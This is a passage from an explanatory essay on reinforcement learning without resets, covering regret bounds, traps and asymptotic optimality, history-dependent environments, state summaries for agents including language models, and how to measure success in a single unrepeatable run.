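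Jaksch and colleagues measure regret against the best possible long-run average reward. Their algorithm, UCRL2, keeps track of every MDP that is statistically plausible given its data. Like SimGolf, it is optimistic: it picks the plausible MDP that promises the highest average reward and follows the best policy for it. UCRL2 makes a new plan whenever it has doubled its experience of some state and action. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and rewards between 0 and 1, its regret after $T$ steps is at most

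$$34\, D S \sqrt{A T \log(T/\delta)}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Jaksch and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For any algorithm, there is some MDP with the same $S$, $A$ and $D$ in which the expected regret is at least

$$0.015\,\sqrt{D S A T}.$$

(This requires at least ten states and ten actions, a diameter of at least $20\log_A S$, and $T \geq DSA$.) Dividing by $T$ gives the average regret per step. A learner needs at least $0.000225\,DSA/\varepsilon^2$ steps to bring this average down to ε in that MDP.

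For example, with 100 states, 10 actions, a target of 0.01 and a diameter of 100, the minimum is 225,000 steps, or about six hours for a robot that takes ten steps a second. Increasing the diameter to 10,000 raises the minimum 100-fold, to 22.5 million steps, or 26 days.

These figures describe a worst-case environment, and a real table may be easier. UCRL2's own guarantee is far less useful as a forecast, because with the smaller diameter and δ at 0.05 it takes effect only after about 10¹⁸ steps, or three billion years at the same speed. That number of steps also grows with the square of the diameter. *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (Tossou, Basu and Dimitrakakis, 2019) later matched the lower bound up to constants and logarithms with an algorithm called UCRL-V, so the hundredfold increase is roughly right for the best algorithms too.

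If the agent cannot get back to some state, the diameter and the upper bound are both infinite, so the bound guarantees nothing. Jaksch and colleagues explain that the diameter matters because a learner that tries an inferior action may land in a bad part of the environment and need up to $D$ steps to get out. In Heaven or Hell, it never gets out. Even a finite diameter helps little if it is longer than the time the agent has to act. The shop's agent makes 365 daily decisions, so it can't repair a ruined reputation within the year if recovery takes 400 days.

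An environment can have an infinite diameter without being dangerous. In the Taxi benchmark, a program describes each state by the taxi's position, the passenger's position and the destination. 100 of the 500 combinations can never occur, but they still make the diameter infinite. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) reports that the regret of UCRL, the family of methods that includes UCRL2, grew in proportion to time on this problem. An optimistic learner can keep assuming that some move leads to a highly rewarding state that doesn't exist. A modified algorithm, TUCRL, learned normally, although its regret can never slow to logarithmic growth, whereas UCRL's can in a communicating MDP. Designers should therefore remove impossible states from the description before they judge an environment by its diameter.

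The diameter can also exaggerate the difficulty. If the arm would need 10,000 steps to balance the mug on its handle, the diameter is at least 10,000, even if no task requires this. More recent bounds use the *bias span*, which is the most total reward an agent can lose by starting in a bad state instead of a good one, if it follows the best policy from then on. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the span is never larger than the diameter.

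A learner that doesn't know the span can incur more regret. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) separates the regret that keeps growing with time from a one-off start-up regret. In small environments, an algorithm that knows the span can keep the start-up regret roughly proportional to it. An algorithm that doesn't know the span, but still achieves the best possible long-run rate, must in the worst case incur start-up regret of roughly the span squared. For a span of 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is about a million points instead of about a thousand.

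### Learning from one unbroken run

Weak communication is one of the most general conditions under which researchers have proved that an agent can learn online, according to *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026). Under this condition, the best long-run average reward is the same from every starting state. This is because the agent can get from any state in a core set to any other, and it eventually leaves the states outside that set for good, whatever it does.

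Until recently, though, theorists could not say how much experience an agent needs in this class when all of it comes from a single run, unless they made further assumptions about the data. *Learning Policy from a Single Trajectory in Average-Reward Markov Decision Process* (Lee, Ryu and Aggarwal, June 2026) gave the first guarantees without those assumptions. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of steps needed to find a policy whose average reward is within ε of the best grows as 1/ε² for its value-based method, SAVIC, and as 1/ε⁴ for its policy-based method, SCPMA. Halving the permitted error therefore takes 4 times as many steps with SAVIC and 16 times as many with SCPMA. An earlier result that relied on the extra assumptions grew as 1/ε⁸, so halving the error took 256 times as many.

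SAVIC collects its data with a fixed *behaviour policy*, which gives every action some chance in every state. It first runs long enough to leave the opening states, then lists the states it sees afterwards. It estimates values from what happens after each visit to a state. Whenever the run returns to a state and the agent repeats an action, the next state is an independent sample. These returns partly replace the local simulator that SimGolf uses, but the learner has to wait for them. Finally, SAVIC adds a little randomness to the learned policy so that an agent starting anywhere will reach the core.

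The wait can be long because the main term in the step count is inversely proportional to how often the behaviour policy visits the rarest state-action pair in the core. If it visits that pair once in a million steps, the term includes a factor of a million.

SAVIC also requires a finite number of states and actions. Its user must already know a good deal about the environment, because SAVIC needs several facts in advance, including how long the agent takes to leave the opening states and how long it takes to visit everything in the core. A variant called SAVIC+ needs none of these facts, but it works only in communicating MDPs. Both guarantees concern the quality of the finished policy and don't limit what the agent loses while collecting its data.

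Multichain environments remain excluded. On the open table, for example, a behaviour policy that tries everything will eventually push the mug over the edge. SAVIC would then treat all the time with the mug on the table as the opening phase, list only the states with the mug on the floor, and learn an excellent policy for those states alone.

Lee and Ryu do have a method for multichain MDPs, the first that works without building a model of the environment. But its sample guarantees assume a generative model, which lets the learner sample transitions from any state. The guarantees also compare the result only with *positive* policies, which give every action some chance in every state. On the open table, every positive policy eventually loses the mug, so a policy could match the best of them and still have a long-run average of zero. The policy the owner wants never makes the fatal push, so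 it isn't positive and is left out of the comparison.

### How a trapped agent can count as optimal

Since no learner can guarantee low regret in every environment, some theorists have settled for a weaker goal. A policy is *asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment of some class, its value approaches the best value still available:

$$V^{*}(h_t) - V^{\pi}(h_t) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

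Here $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$, $V^{\pi}$ is the value of continuing with the agent's policy, and $V^{*}$ is the value of switching to the best possible policy at that point. *Strong* asymptotic optimality requires the gap between these values to shrink to zero with probability 1. *Weak* asymptotic optimality only requires the average gap so far to shrink in the same way, so the agent may keep making mistakes as long as they take up a shrinking share of its time. The class of environments is usually very broad. Cohen and colleagues use every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate, including those where the probabilities depend on the whole past.

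The definition has a loophole because it measures both values from the agent's current state. After choosing Hell, the agent can get at most 0. It gets 0, so the gap is 0 and the agent is acting optimally from then on. Plaut and colleagues note that this standard counts such an agent as a success. Likewise, if the shop goes bankrupt on day 3, every policy is optimal from day 4. Low regret, by contrast, requires the agent to do about as well as it could have done from the beginning.

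Leike works out when the loophole is harmless. The test compares an agent that follows the worst possible policy for a while and then switches to the best with an agent that follows the best policy throughout. The environment is *recoverable* if the gap between their expected future rewards at the moment of the switch shrinks to zero as the switch comes later. In a recoverable environment, under mild conditions on discounting, an agent's regret grows more slowly than $T$ if its expected shortfall from the best policy shrinks to zero.

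Whether an environment is recoverable depends on both the environment and the discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, the next 459 steps carry 99% of the weight on future rewards, whatever the agent's age. An agent that needs 500 unrewarded steps to recover therefore loses nearly all the discounted reward available to it. If the agent looks further ahead as it gets older, the same 500 steps matter less and less. Leike shows that, with this kind of discounting, every weakly communicating environment with finitely many states is recoverable.

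### Why thorough explorers end up in traps

An agent can fall into a trap and still be asymptotically optimal. In a broad enough class of environments, it has to seek out traps to be asymptotically optimal. Leike explains that the agent can never stop exploring, because a route that was worthless before may later lead somewhere good. It also has to explore every trap, in case the trap contains something valuable. Leike concludes, in a formulation that Toby Ord suggested, that outside recoverable environments an agent either falls into a trap or fails to be asymptotically optimal.

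Cohen and colleagues prove this formally. If an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then any given event, such as the agent's destruction, will with probability 1 either happen or become inaccessible, meaning that the agent eventually stops getting recognisable opportunities to bring it about. If the agent is only weakly asymptotically optimal, either the event happens or the opportunities become too rare to make up a steady share of the agent's time.

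The proof first shows that the agent must try everything infinitely often. Suppose it pushes the mug towards the edge 500 times and then stops for good. Some other environment would have looked exactly the same so far, but would give the maximum reward forever after the 501st push. An asymptotically optimal agent has to succeed in that environment too, and it can't tell which one it is in, so it has to push again. The same argument applies after any number of pushes. If each push has at least a 1% chance of sending the mug over, the chance that the mug is still on the table after 500 pushes is at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, and it approaches zero as the pushes continue.

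The theorem assumes that the true environment offers no way to get nearly the maximum reward forever. Otherwise, the agent could find such a way and safely stop exploring. But Cohen and colleagues found that the conclusion holds for all existing asymptotically optimal agents even without this assumption. One of these agents uses *Thompson sampling*: it picks an environment at random from those it still considers possible, acts for a while as if it were real, and then picks again. As long as the agent gives some probability to an environment where the fatal push brings high reward, it will eventually pick that environment and push.

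The theorem does allow a harmless outcome, because an event can become inaccessible without the agent being incapacitated. If somebody fits a rim to the table, for example, "the mug falls" becomes inaccessible, but the arm can still work. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that can no longer reach its own destruction as "incapacitated" because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of freedom before it became unable to harm itself, which is plausible for an autopilot.

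A more serious limitation is that the class of possible worlds is so broad. The agent has to push again only because it must allow for a world where push number 501 leads to paradise. A designer who knows enough about the environment to rule out such worlds can remove the reason to push. But Heaven or Hell shows that even two possible worlds are enough to cause trouble if the designer can't tell which is real. The theorem also doesn't establish when the harm will happen, so an agent might work safely for years before its exploration ruins it.

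An agent can avoid this outcome by giving up asymptotic optimality. A Bayesian agent starts with a probability for each possible environment, updates these as it learns, and explores only when it expects to gain by it. Cohen and colleagues give an example with a discount factor of 0.9. One action always gives a reward of 0.5, while the other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, with a 50% chance that the change never comes. On a scale where receiving 0.5 forever is worth 0.5, trying the uncertain action once at the start is worth 0.5875, so the agent should explore. If it tries the action at step 100 and still gets nothing, any later try is worth at most about 0.455, so it should stop for good, even though it will then miss a change that comes at step 1,000. Cohen and colleagues think this is reasonable, given what unlimited exploration leads to.

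Such an agent's performance depends on the probabilities it starts with. Leike proves that an unlucky choice of these probabilities can make a Bayesian agent keep repeating almost any behavior that brings some reward, because it believes that any deviation will probably lead to Hell. An arm with such beliefs would never push its mug off the table, but it might also keep setting the mug down beside the coaster forever, earning reward only when the mug happened to slide on.

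## When outcomes depend on the whole past

The diameter and the methods that learn from a single run both assume that an agent can recognise a state when it returns to it. The shop's agent can't do this, because a Tuesday in November may have the same stock, prices and orders as a Tuesday in May and still turn out differently. The difference comes from something that happened long before and is no longer visible.

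### A new environment at every step

Bowling and Elelimy model such cases with a *history process*, which assumes little more than a finite set of actions and a finite set of observations. A history is the full list of what the agent has done and observed so far, $h_t = (a_1, o_1, \dots, a_t, o_t)$. The environment is a function $e$ that takes this history and the next action, and gives a probability for each possible next observation:

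$$o_{t+1} \sim e(h_t, a_{t+1})$$

The reward depends only on the action and the observation. The environment has no state in the MDP sense, and there is no guarantee that the agent can return to any earlier situation.

Once a history $h$ has happened, everything that can follow it forms an environment of its own:

$$e_h(h', a) = e(h \cdot h', a)$$

Here $h \cdot h'$ means $h$ followed by the later history $h'$. Each step therefore puts the agent in a new environment, and because a history only gets longer, the agent can never enter the same environment twice. Bowling and Elelimy point out that a reader can never return to the state of not having read their sentence.

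This is also formally true of a video game with a reset button, since the agent's history keeps growing from one game to the next. But the future has the same probabilities after every reset, so the new environment behaves exactly like the old one. An MDP is a history process in which the latest observation is enough to determine what can follow. For the keypad door, the last three digits are enough. The hard cases are those where many different histories lead to different futures and nobody knows which differences between the histories matter.

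An agent in a history process needs a rule for ignoring some differences between histories. Bowling and Elelimy give the agent a finite set of states and a fixed rule that assigns every history to one of them. The shop's agent might use "low stock, good reviews" as one such state. The agent's policy selects actions based on the current state, and a separate *learning rule* sets the policy based on the whole history. Because the states only summarize the history, they may not satisfy the Markov assumption. Behdin and colleagues warn that the standard convergence results for reinforcement learning depend on that assumption, and ask researchers to check which results still hold without it.

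Bowling and Elelimy judge an agent afterwards, by how well it handled the situations it actually reached, a standard they call hindsight rationality. They don't promise success in advance, because the environment may have no regularity that an agent could learn.

### Too many histories to learn one by one

Suppose the shop's agent has only 4 possible actions a day and makes one of 10 possible observations. Each day can then go in 40 ways, and ten days can go in

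$$40^{10} \approx 10^{16}$$

ways. A computer that checked a million histories a second would need more than 300 years to go through them. For a full year the number of histories is about 10⁵⁸⁵, and the agent will live through exactly one of them. If the latest observation were a complete description of the state, the agent would have only 40 pairs of state and action to learn about, and it would meet each pair about nine times a year on average.

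This growth is known as the *curse of history*, a term that *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) applies to planning when the agent cannot see the full state. A learner therefore has to treat some different histories as alike. If it groups too few together, it never sees the same situation twice and can't learn from experience, but if it groups too many, it mixes up situations that call for different actions.

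### Why a short memory can fail

The simplest way to group histories is to keep only the most recent part. Suppose the shop's agent remembers only the last 30 days. On 1 November a new supplier offers it stock for £500 less than usual. In one history the agent is free to accept, but in another it signed an exclusive contract with its current supplier on 1 February, and accepting would bring a £20,000 penalty. October was the same in both histories, so the agent has the same memories and has to decide by the same rule.

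If the agent accepts, it gains £500 in the first history and loses £19,500 in the second. Suppose one in a hundred histories with this October includes a contract. Accepting then earns £300 on average, so the best rule for an agent with this memory is to accept, even though it will occasionally break a contract. An agent that remembered the contract would accept only when there was none, and would earn £495 on average.

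Lengthening the window to reach back to 1 February would make it cover 273 days, for which there are about 10⁴³⁷ possible histories. A single yes-or-no entry, "exclusive contract signed", would solve the problem completely. The past can therefore be summarized compactly here, but not by the last 30 days, and somebody has to know in February that the entry will matter in November.

Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs*, worked out conditions under which a recent window is good enough. Their agent acts at random in one unbroken run, counts which windows follow which, and plans as though each window were a state. Two conditions make this work. Whatever the agent does, every hidden state must be able to follow every other within one step, with a probability of at least α. And every observation must be possible in every hidden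 state, with a probability of at least β. The loss from using a window of $m$ observations is then at most

$$\frac{4(1-\rho)^{m-1}}{(1-\gamma)^2}, \qquad \rho = S\alpha\beta,$$

where $S$ is the number of hidden states, γ is the discount factor, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. The loss shrinks as the window grows because the hidden state keeps getting shuffled, so old events stop mattering. A signed contract breaks the first condition, since it doesn't have a fair chance of vanishing overnight.

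Even where the conditions hold, the guarantee is weak. With 10 observations, β and ρ can each be at most 0.1, so each extra step in the window lowers the limit on the loss by at most a tenth. Halving that limit takes at least seven more steps. With 4 actions, each step multiplies the data the guarantee requires by at least 1,600, so seven steps multiply it by more than 10²². The proof requires this much data, but a real learner may need far less. With Jordan and Kamgarpour's method, halving the permitted estimation error takes about 4 times as much data, an improvement on the roughly 16 times implied by earlier results.

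### Resetting without knowing where you are

An agent that can't see the state can still deliberately make its past irrelevant. Even-Dar and colleagues prove that such an agent always has an *approximate reset* as long as the environment is communicating.

The agent's *belief* assigns a probability to each hidden state. A strategy is an approximate reset if, after a set number of steps, any two starting beliefs lead to nearly the same expected belief. Acting at random is enough. For example, if a robot arm with a covered camera pushes a mug at random around a table with a rim, the mug's starting position no longer matters after enough pushes. The mug's position is still uncertain, but the uncertainty is the same every time, so the agent can compare policies fairly by pushing at random before trying each one. If one round of random pushing halves the difference between any two beliefs, ten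 rounds reduce it to about a thousandth.

Environments that run in cycles add a complication. If the hidden state alternates between two values, it returns to its starting value after any even number of steps, however randomly the agent acts. Even-Dar and colleagues therefore mix in imaginary "stay" actions, which the agent counts but does not carry out. This makes the number of real steps random and breaks the cycle.

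Their first algorithm tries every policy that lasts $t$ steps, with an approximate reset after each trial. It then uses the best one repeatedly, resetting between uses, and later moves on to a larger $t$. The resets continue forever, but they take up a shrinking share of the time. Suppose each round of a reset takes 100 steps and halves the error, and the agent repeats rounds until the error is down to $1/t$. It then spends half its time resetting when $t$ is 1,000, but less than 2% when $t$ is 100,000. In the limit, the agent earns the best possible average reward.

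The search becomes impractical long before then, however. With 4 actions and 10 observations, there are about 4 million policies lasting two steps and about 10⁶⁷ lasting three. Instead of testing policies one by one, a second algorithm acts at random after each reset, estimates how likely each short history is, and plans from these estimates. Its running time does not depend on the number of hidden states, but it grows exponentially with the *horizon time*, which is how long the best strategy takes to get close to its long-run average reward. In this example, each step has 40 possible action-observation pairs, and each extra step in the planned policy multiplies the number of exploratory runs by 40⁴, or about 2.6 million. Even-Dar and colleagues think that no algorithm could do much better in so general a setting.

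An approximate reset also requires an environment where the agent can recover from random behaviour, which rules out the open table. In the shop, the agent would have to set prices and sign contracts at random until its earlier decisions no longer mattered, which could take longer than the year it has.

### Giving a language model the current state

A language-model agent's input usually contains the text of everything it has done so far. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (Yuan and Xie, 2026) tests what happens when the model gets an explicit summary instead.

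The first experiments used small neural networks and a lock that opens after ten correct choices in a row, where any mistake sends the agent back to the start. A network given its current position learned the sequence within 30,000 steps, while one given the list of its past actions had not reached the goal after 800,000.

They then trained two small language models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on three kinds of puzzle. In Sudoku and Futoshiki the player fills a grid with numbers, and in Sokoban the player pushes boxes onto targets. After a short warm-up on examples, each model trained with GRPO and received a reward of 1 for a solved puzzle and 0 otherwise. One version saw the starting board and its own moves since then. Another saw only the current board. A third saw every board and every move so far. During training the real puzzle supplied the boards, while in the tests a separate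 model predicted each new board from the last board and the chosen move. The table gives the average share of attempts that solved the puzzle:

| Model and input | Sudoku | Sokoban | Futoshiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, past moves | 93.5% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, all boards and moves | 91.1% | 57.4% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, current board only | 97.1% | 76.1% | 75.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, past moves | 0.0% | 1.0% | 61.3% |
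| Qwen2.5-3B, all boards and moves | 83.0% | 43.6% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, current board only | 86.0% | 89.7% | 79.8% |

Much of the gain came from showing the model the boards, but discarding old boards also helped, even though it left the model with less information. Two players can reach the same board by filling the same squares in a different order. A model given only the current board treats these cases as identical from the start, while a model given the whole history has to learn that the order doesn't matter. On puzzles harder than those in training, the current-board version still beat the past-moves version every time, though its Sokoban score with Qwen3-4B fell to 31.6%.

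Sparse rewards caused part of the gap. In another test, Yuan and Xie skipped the warm-up and told the models exactly how good each move was. Qwen3-4B then solved 54.8% of Futoshiki puzzles from past moves and 64.8% from the current board, a much smaller gap than before. For Qwen2.5-3B on Sudoku, however, the gap stayed wide, at 28.9% from past moves and 83.4% from the current board.

Logic puzzles are an easy case for this method. The board contains everything that matters for the next move, each move has exactly one possible result, and the researchers knew both facts in advance. They also made the models answer without step-by-step reasoning, because a model that reasons tends to work out the future boards in its own text. This restriction isolates the effect of the summary, but it handicaps the version that has to track the board on its own.

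Yuan and Xie suggest the same approach for programming and mathematics. In programming, the state would be the current code and its test results, and in mathematics it would be the set of results proved so far. These summaries are plausible, but they can leave things out. For example, the current code may not show that a customer rejected an earlier fix.

Errors in the summary also add up. For tasks with $H$ steps and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, Yuan and Xie's guarantee allows a loss of up to $2H^3\varepsilon$ if the predicted state is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. If one prediction in 10,000 is wrong, the limit for a ten-step task is 0.2 points out of a possible 10. For a hundred-step task, it is 200 points out of a possible 100, so the guarantee doesn't usefully limit the loss.

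### Four sources of change after training

A summary that works during training can stop working later. Behdin and colleagues name four sources of change that affect a system once it is in use.

The first is the system's own behaviour, which they call *action-induced non-stationarity*. When the ride-hailing company Lyft assigns a driver to a passenger, the trip moves the driver across town and changes which matches are possible next. If the shop's agent runs a sale every Friday, customers learn to wait for Fridays.

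Changes in environment dynamics have causes outside the agent's control, such as seasons, new regulations and ageing hardware. Even an industrial arm that repeats one movement all day gradually loses accuracy as its joints wear.

The people in charge may also change their goals over time, which Behdin and colleagues call *evolving goals*. For example, the shop's owner might decide in June to accept lower profits for faster growth.

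Finally, there is *emergent novelty*, meaning sequences of actions and observations that never came up in training. The counting argument implies that such sequences are almost certain to occur in a long enough run. Behdin and colleagues also appeal to the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far too complex for any agent to represent fully. The most dangerous cases are rare disasters that an agent has never seen and may treat as impossible.

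Most systems face several of these sources at once. Behdin and colleagues judge that the main problem is novelty for Cursor Tab, the system's own actions for Lyft, and changed dynamics for robots moved from a simulator to the real world.

In a history process, the environment is a single fixed function of the past, so its rules never change. They only seem to change to an agent whose summary of the past leaves out the cause. Adding the missing information can sometimes help. A record of past sales would help the shop's agent predict how customers respond to the next one, and a calendar would prepare it for Christmas, but neither would prepare it for a new tax. Evolving goals fit the model less neatly, because Bowling and Elelimy's reward is also a fixed function. A designer can include them by making the owner's current instructions part of what the agent observes.

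### How much of the past matters

Most details of the past make no difference to what an agent should do, although the counting argument allows for every detail to matter. The shop's agent can forget the order in which two customers paid in March. If most real environments are like this, a compact state may be enough.

*Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (Hutter, 2014) gives this reply a theoretical basis. An agent can group two histories together if every action is worth nearly the same after both, even if the groups don't form an MDP, so it doesn't need a summary that predicts everything. If there are 4 actions and the agent sorts the value of each into 100 bands, there are at most 100 million groups, however long the history is. Hutter suggests that this may explain why algorithms designed for MDPs sometimes work well outside them.

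*Exact Reduction of Huge Action Spaces in General Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of actions. The same method would give a shop with 50 possible prices up to 10¹⁰⁰ groups. The paper lowers this limit by splitting one large choice into a sequence of smaller ones. A more basic difficulty is that sorting histories this way requires knowing what each action is worth, which is what the learner is trying to find out, so Hutter's result shows that a compact state exists but doesn't give the learner a way to find it.

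Dobson and colleagues show how to build a compact summary when the agent already has a correct model of the environment and plans for a fixed number of steps. They assume that a guess of the hidden state from a single observation is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the state is. If ρ is 0.2, there is a more than 99% chance that at least one of 21 successive guesses is right. The agent can't tell which guess was right, so it keeps a probability for each possible time of the latest correct one. It can then use these probabilities and its recent history to estimate the current state. Unlike Jordan and Kamgarpour's method, this doesn't require old events to lose their influence.

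A single hidden contract is therefore no obstacle, since a coin toss guesses correctly half the time whether one exists. But if the shop's past includes 20 independent yes-or-no facts that the agent can't infer from what it observes, they can combine in about a million ways. Then ρ is at most about one in a million, and the agent would need nearly 5 million guesses for the same confidence. A written list of the 20 facts would remove the need to guess and take almost no memory, provided that the designer knew which facts to list.

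Experiments can test whether an agent finds a good summary by itself. Tang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built a grid world in *Forager* where an agent gathers mushrooms and sees only the squares around it. In one test the mushrooms grow in two areas. For a while one colour is worth collecting in the first area and everything in the second is harmful, and then the areas swap roles without warning. Tang and colleagues ran each agent for 10 million steps without resets and compared it with a search program that could see the whole grid and the current rewards.

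Very simple summaries helped a lot. DQN, a standard method that learns values, at times matched the search program when given a running average of its recent rewards as an extra input. PPO, a standard method that adjusts its policy directly, got steadily worse without any memory. A version with a *recurrent* network, which carries its own summary from one step to the next, came very close to the search program. But all the agents did worse when Tang and colleagues stopped their learning halfway through. The summaries made it easier to adapt to each swap, but the agents still had to keep learning.

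The agents did much worse in a second test, where the tasks never stopped changing. There were four areas, each with its own species of mushroom, and the value of each species rose and fell over time. Every 100 steps, a 10-step signal showed which area was best. Once the agent had eaten 10,000 mushrooms of one species, that species died out and was replaced by one with a new colour and new rewards. After 10 million steps, no learning agent had overtaken a simple program that searched the squares in view, although that program had access to the current rewards. All the learning agents fell well short of the program with a view of the whole grid, and the recurrent network did no better than the running average.

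A compact state existed in this second test, because the whole simulation runs in a small, fixed amount of memory. But the agents could not find a good enough summary in one run of 10 million steps. The shop's agent has only 365 steps, so its designer would do better to give it a list of contracts than to rely on it to learn to keep one.

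## Measuring success when nothing can be rerun

At the end of the year, the shop's owner has to judge the agent from a single profit figure. Reinforcement learning usually judges a policy by its *expected return*, which is the average return over all the runs that could follow from the same start. With resets, a designer can estimate this by running the policy a thousand times and averaging the scores. The shop's owner has only one run, and can't tell how much of an £80,000 profit is due to the policy and how much to the year's trading conditions.

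Researchers also rely on reruns before the final test. In *Lifetime tuning is incompatible with continual reinforcement learning*, Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues (2025) describe how designers choose settings for Atari agents. The designers try each setting for 200 million frames, then report results over the same number of frames. Each setting is therefore tested for a full lifetime in the environment where the agent will be judged.

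### When one long run is enough

One long run can replace many short ones if its average reward over time settles at the same figure as the average over many runs. A reward process with this property is *ergodic*. The term here applies to the rewards under one policy, not to the whole environment. According to *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026), the two averages agree in the long run if the environment is an MDP with finitely many states and the policy ends up moving around the same set of states wherever it starts, without visiting them in a fixed cycle. A robot arm that keeps moving a mug around a table with a rim will often meet these conditions, and when it does, a long enough recording is a fair test of its policy.

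A single shop's average earnings over time may differ from the average across many shops. Suppose half of all new shops win loyal customers and earn £300 a day from then on, while the other half close within a month. The average across all the shops is then £150 a day, but each shop's own long-run average is either £300 or zero.

### A bet that grows on average and ruins most players

The two averages can also differ when each reward depends on how much the agent has already earned. In a standard example, a player starts with £100 and bets all their money on a fair coin toss each round. Heads multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5 and tails by 0.6. The average of these multipliers is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group of players grows by 5% a round.

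After two rounds, the four equally likely results are £225, £90, £90 and £36. Their average is £110.25, but three of the four players have lost money. One win and one loss, in either order, multiply wealth by 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. The table compares staking everything with staking a quarter of one's wealth each time, over 100 rounds:

| After 100 rounds | Stake everything | Stake a quarter |
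|---|---|---|
| Average wealth | £13,150 | £346 |
| Median wealth | £0.52 | £186 |
| Players who are ahead | 14% | 69% |

A designer who ranks policies by expected return will choose the one that stakes everything. An owner who uses that policy once has an 86% chance of losing money, and the median result is about 0.5% of the starting wealth. Testing may also get the average wrong, because more than half of it comes from players who throw at least 71 heads. Only about one player in 62,000 does so, and a test of 1,000 episodes will usually include none of them.

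The average is still the right measure for some people. If thousands of players pool their money and share it equally after every round, each gains about 5% a round. A reset has a similar effect. If someone returns the player's money to £100 after each round, banking any winnings and covering any losses, staking everything earns £5 a round in the long run. Without pooling or resets, staking everything each round ruins most players as their results compound.

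Reinforcement learning algorithms don't learn this on their own. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023) simulates ten players over 1,000 rounds of the coin-toss game, and all ten end with almost nothing. Baumann and colleagues report that PPO, trained on the game in the usual way, still lost money, though more slowly. Maximizing the average reward per round does not help, because that method also starts by taking an expectation over the coin toss.

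Training on changes in the logarithm of wealth helps. Heads then adds 0.405 and tails subtracts 0.511, so the average change from staking everything is negative, and it is the same over one long run as across many players. When the designer doesn't know how rewards build on each other, an algorithm can try to learn a suitable transformation from data. *Beyond expected value* (2025) instead combines the usual expected return with an estimate of the growth rate along a single run. But Baumann and colleagues note that researchers have so far applied these methods only to fairly simple environments, such as a simulated lunar lander.

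Expected return sometimes identifies the better policy if it is measured over a long enough period. Baumann and colleagues describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps, but each trip carries a 1% chance that someone in the crowd destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages 89 points a trip and the safe one 80, so a designer who scores single trips will pick the direct route. But after about 1,900 steps, the safe route has the higher expected total. A longer period doesn't help in the coin game, where staking everything has the highest expected wealth over any number of rounds.

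### Discounted, average or total reward

A designer who does want an expectation must still decide how to weigh rewards at different times. The usual alternative to discounting is the long-run *average reward*:

$$\bar r = \lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]$$

If every policy settles into a steady pattern, a policy's discounted return, averaged over the states it visits, is $\bar r/(1-\gamma)$, where $\bar r$ is its average reward per step. Every discount factor γ therefore ranks policies in the same order as average reward does. A standard textbook calls discounting futile in continuing problems for this reason. Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues (2025), in a longer version of Bowling and Elelimy's *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, reply that the argument depends on the environment being ergodic, and that discounting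 may be useful in other environments.

The choice of discount factor, γ, matters a great deal when a decision is permanent. Suppose a supplier offers the shop £5,000 today to sign a contract that will cost it £20 a day forever. With γ at 0.99, the discounted cost is £2,000, so the agent signs. Over the 365 days that the agent runs the shop, the contract costs £7,300. Sharma and colleagues therefore advise that a learner judged on its whole lifetime needs a discount factor much closer to 1 than usual.

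An agent that maximizes average reward would refuse the contract, but it would also refuse if the supplier offered a million pounds, because a one-off payment adds nothing to an average over infinite time. For the same reason, a shop that closes after three days and one that closes after thirty years both have an average of zero. Behdin and colleagues warn that the measure is meaningful only if the environment is at least weakly communicating. Otherwise, as Elelimy and colleagues point out, an agent may have a high average only because it was lucky enough to end up in a good region.

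For the shop, total profit over the year is a better objective than either. The owner should add an estimate of what the business is worth on 31 December, so that the agent doesn't gain by neglecting customers in December.

### The final policy or the reward along the way

A designer must also decide whether mistakes made during learning count. In their framework for learning with few or no resets, Sharma and colleagues define one measure for each answer. At every step $t$, the learner chooses an action and also names $\pi_t$, its current best guess at a good policy. *Deployed policy evaluation* tests that guess from a fresh start, where $J(\pi)$ is the expected discounted return of policy π and $\pi^*$ is the best policy:

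$$\mathbb{D} = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\left[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t)\right]$$

A lower score is better, and a learner gets one by finding a good policy quickly. The reward it collects while practising does not count. *Continuing policy evaluation* counts only that reward:

$$\mathbb{C} = \lim_{h\to\infty}\frac{1}{h}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{h} r_t\right]$$

Sharma and colleagues would use the first measure for a robot that practises closing a door before anyone relies on it, and the second for a robot that learns to clean a house while people live there. The robot arm resembles the first case if it practises overnight and works during the day. A person can lay the table for a few tests, though not for every practice attempt. The shop's agent trades with real customers from the first day, so its owner should use the second measure over the actual year.

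The two measures can rank methods in opposite orders. In one of Sharma and colleagues' simulated tasks, a gripper moves a mug to marked places on a table, with only rare resets. A standard algorithm's final policy scored 0.32 out of 1, while R3L, a method that deliberately disturbs the scene to practise from new positions, scored 0.96. But the standard algorithm earned 0.012 points per step while learning, against 0.001 for R3L. Sharma and colleagues explain that a standard learner has an incentive to stay at the goal and keep collecting reward, whereas other methods keep leaving it to explore. On the door task, though, a third method, VaPRL, beat the standard algorithm on both measures.

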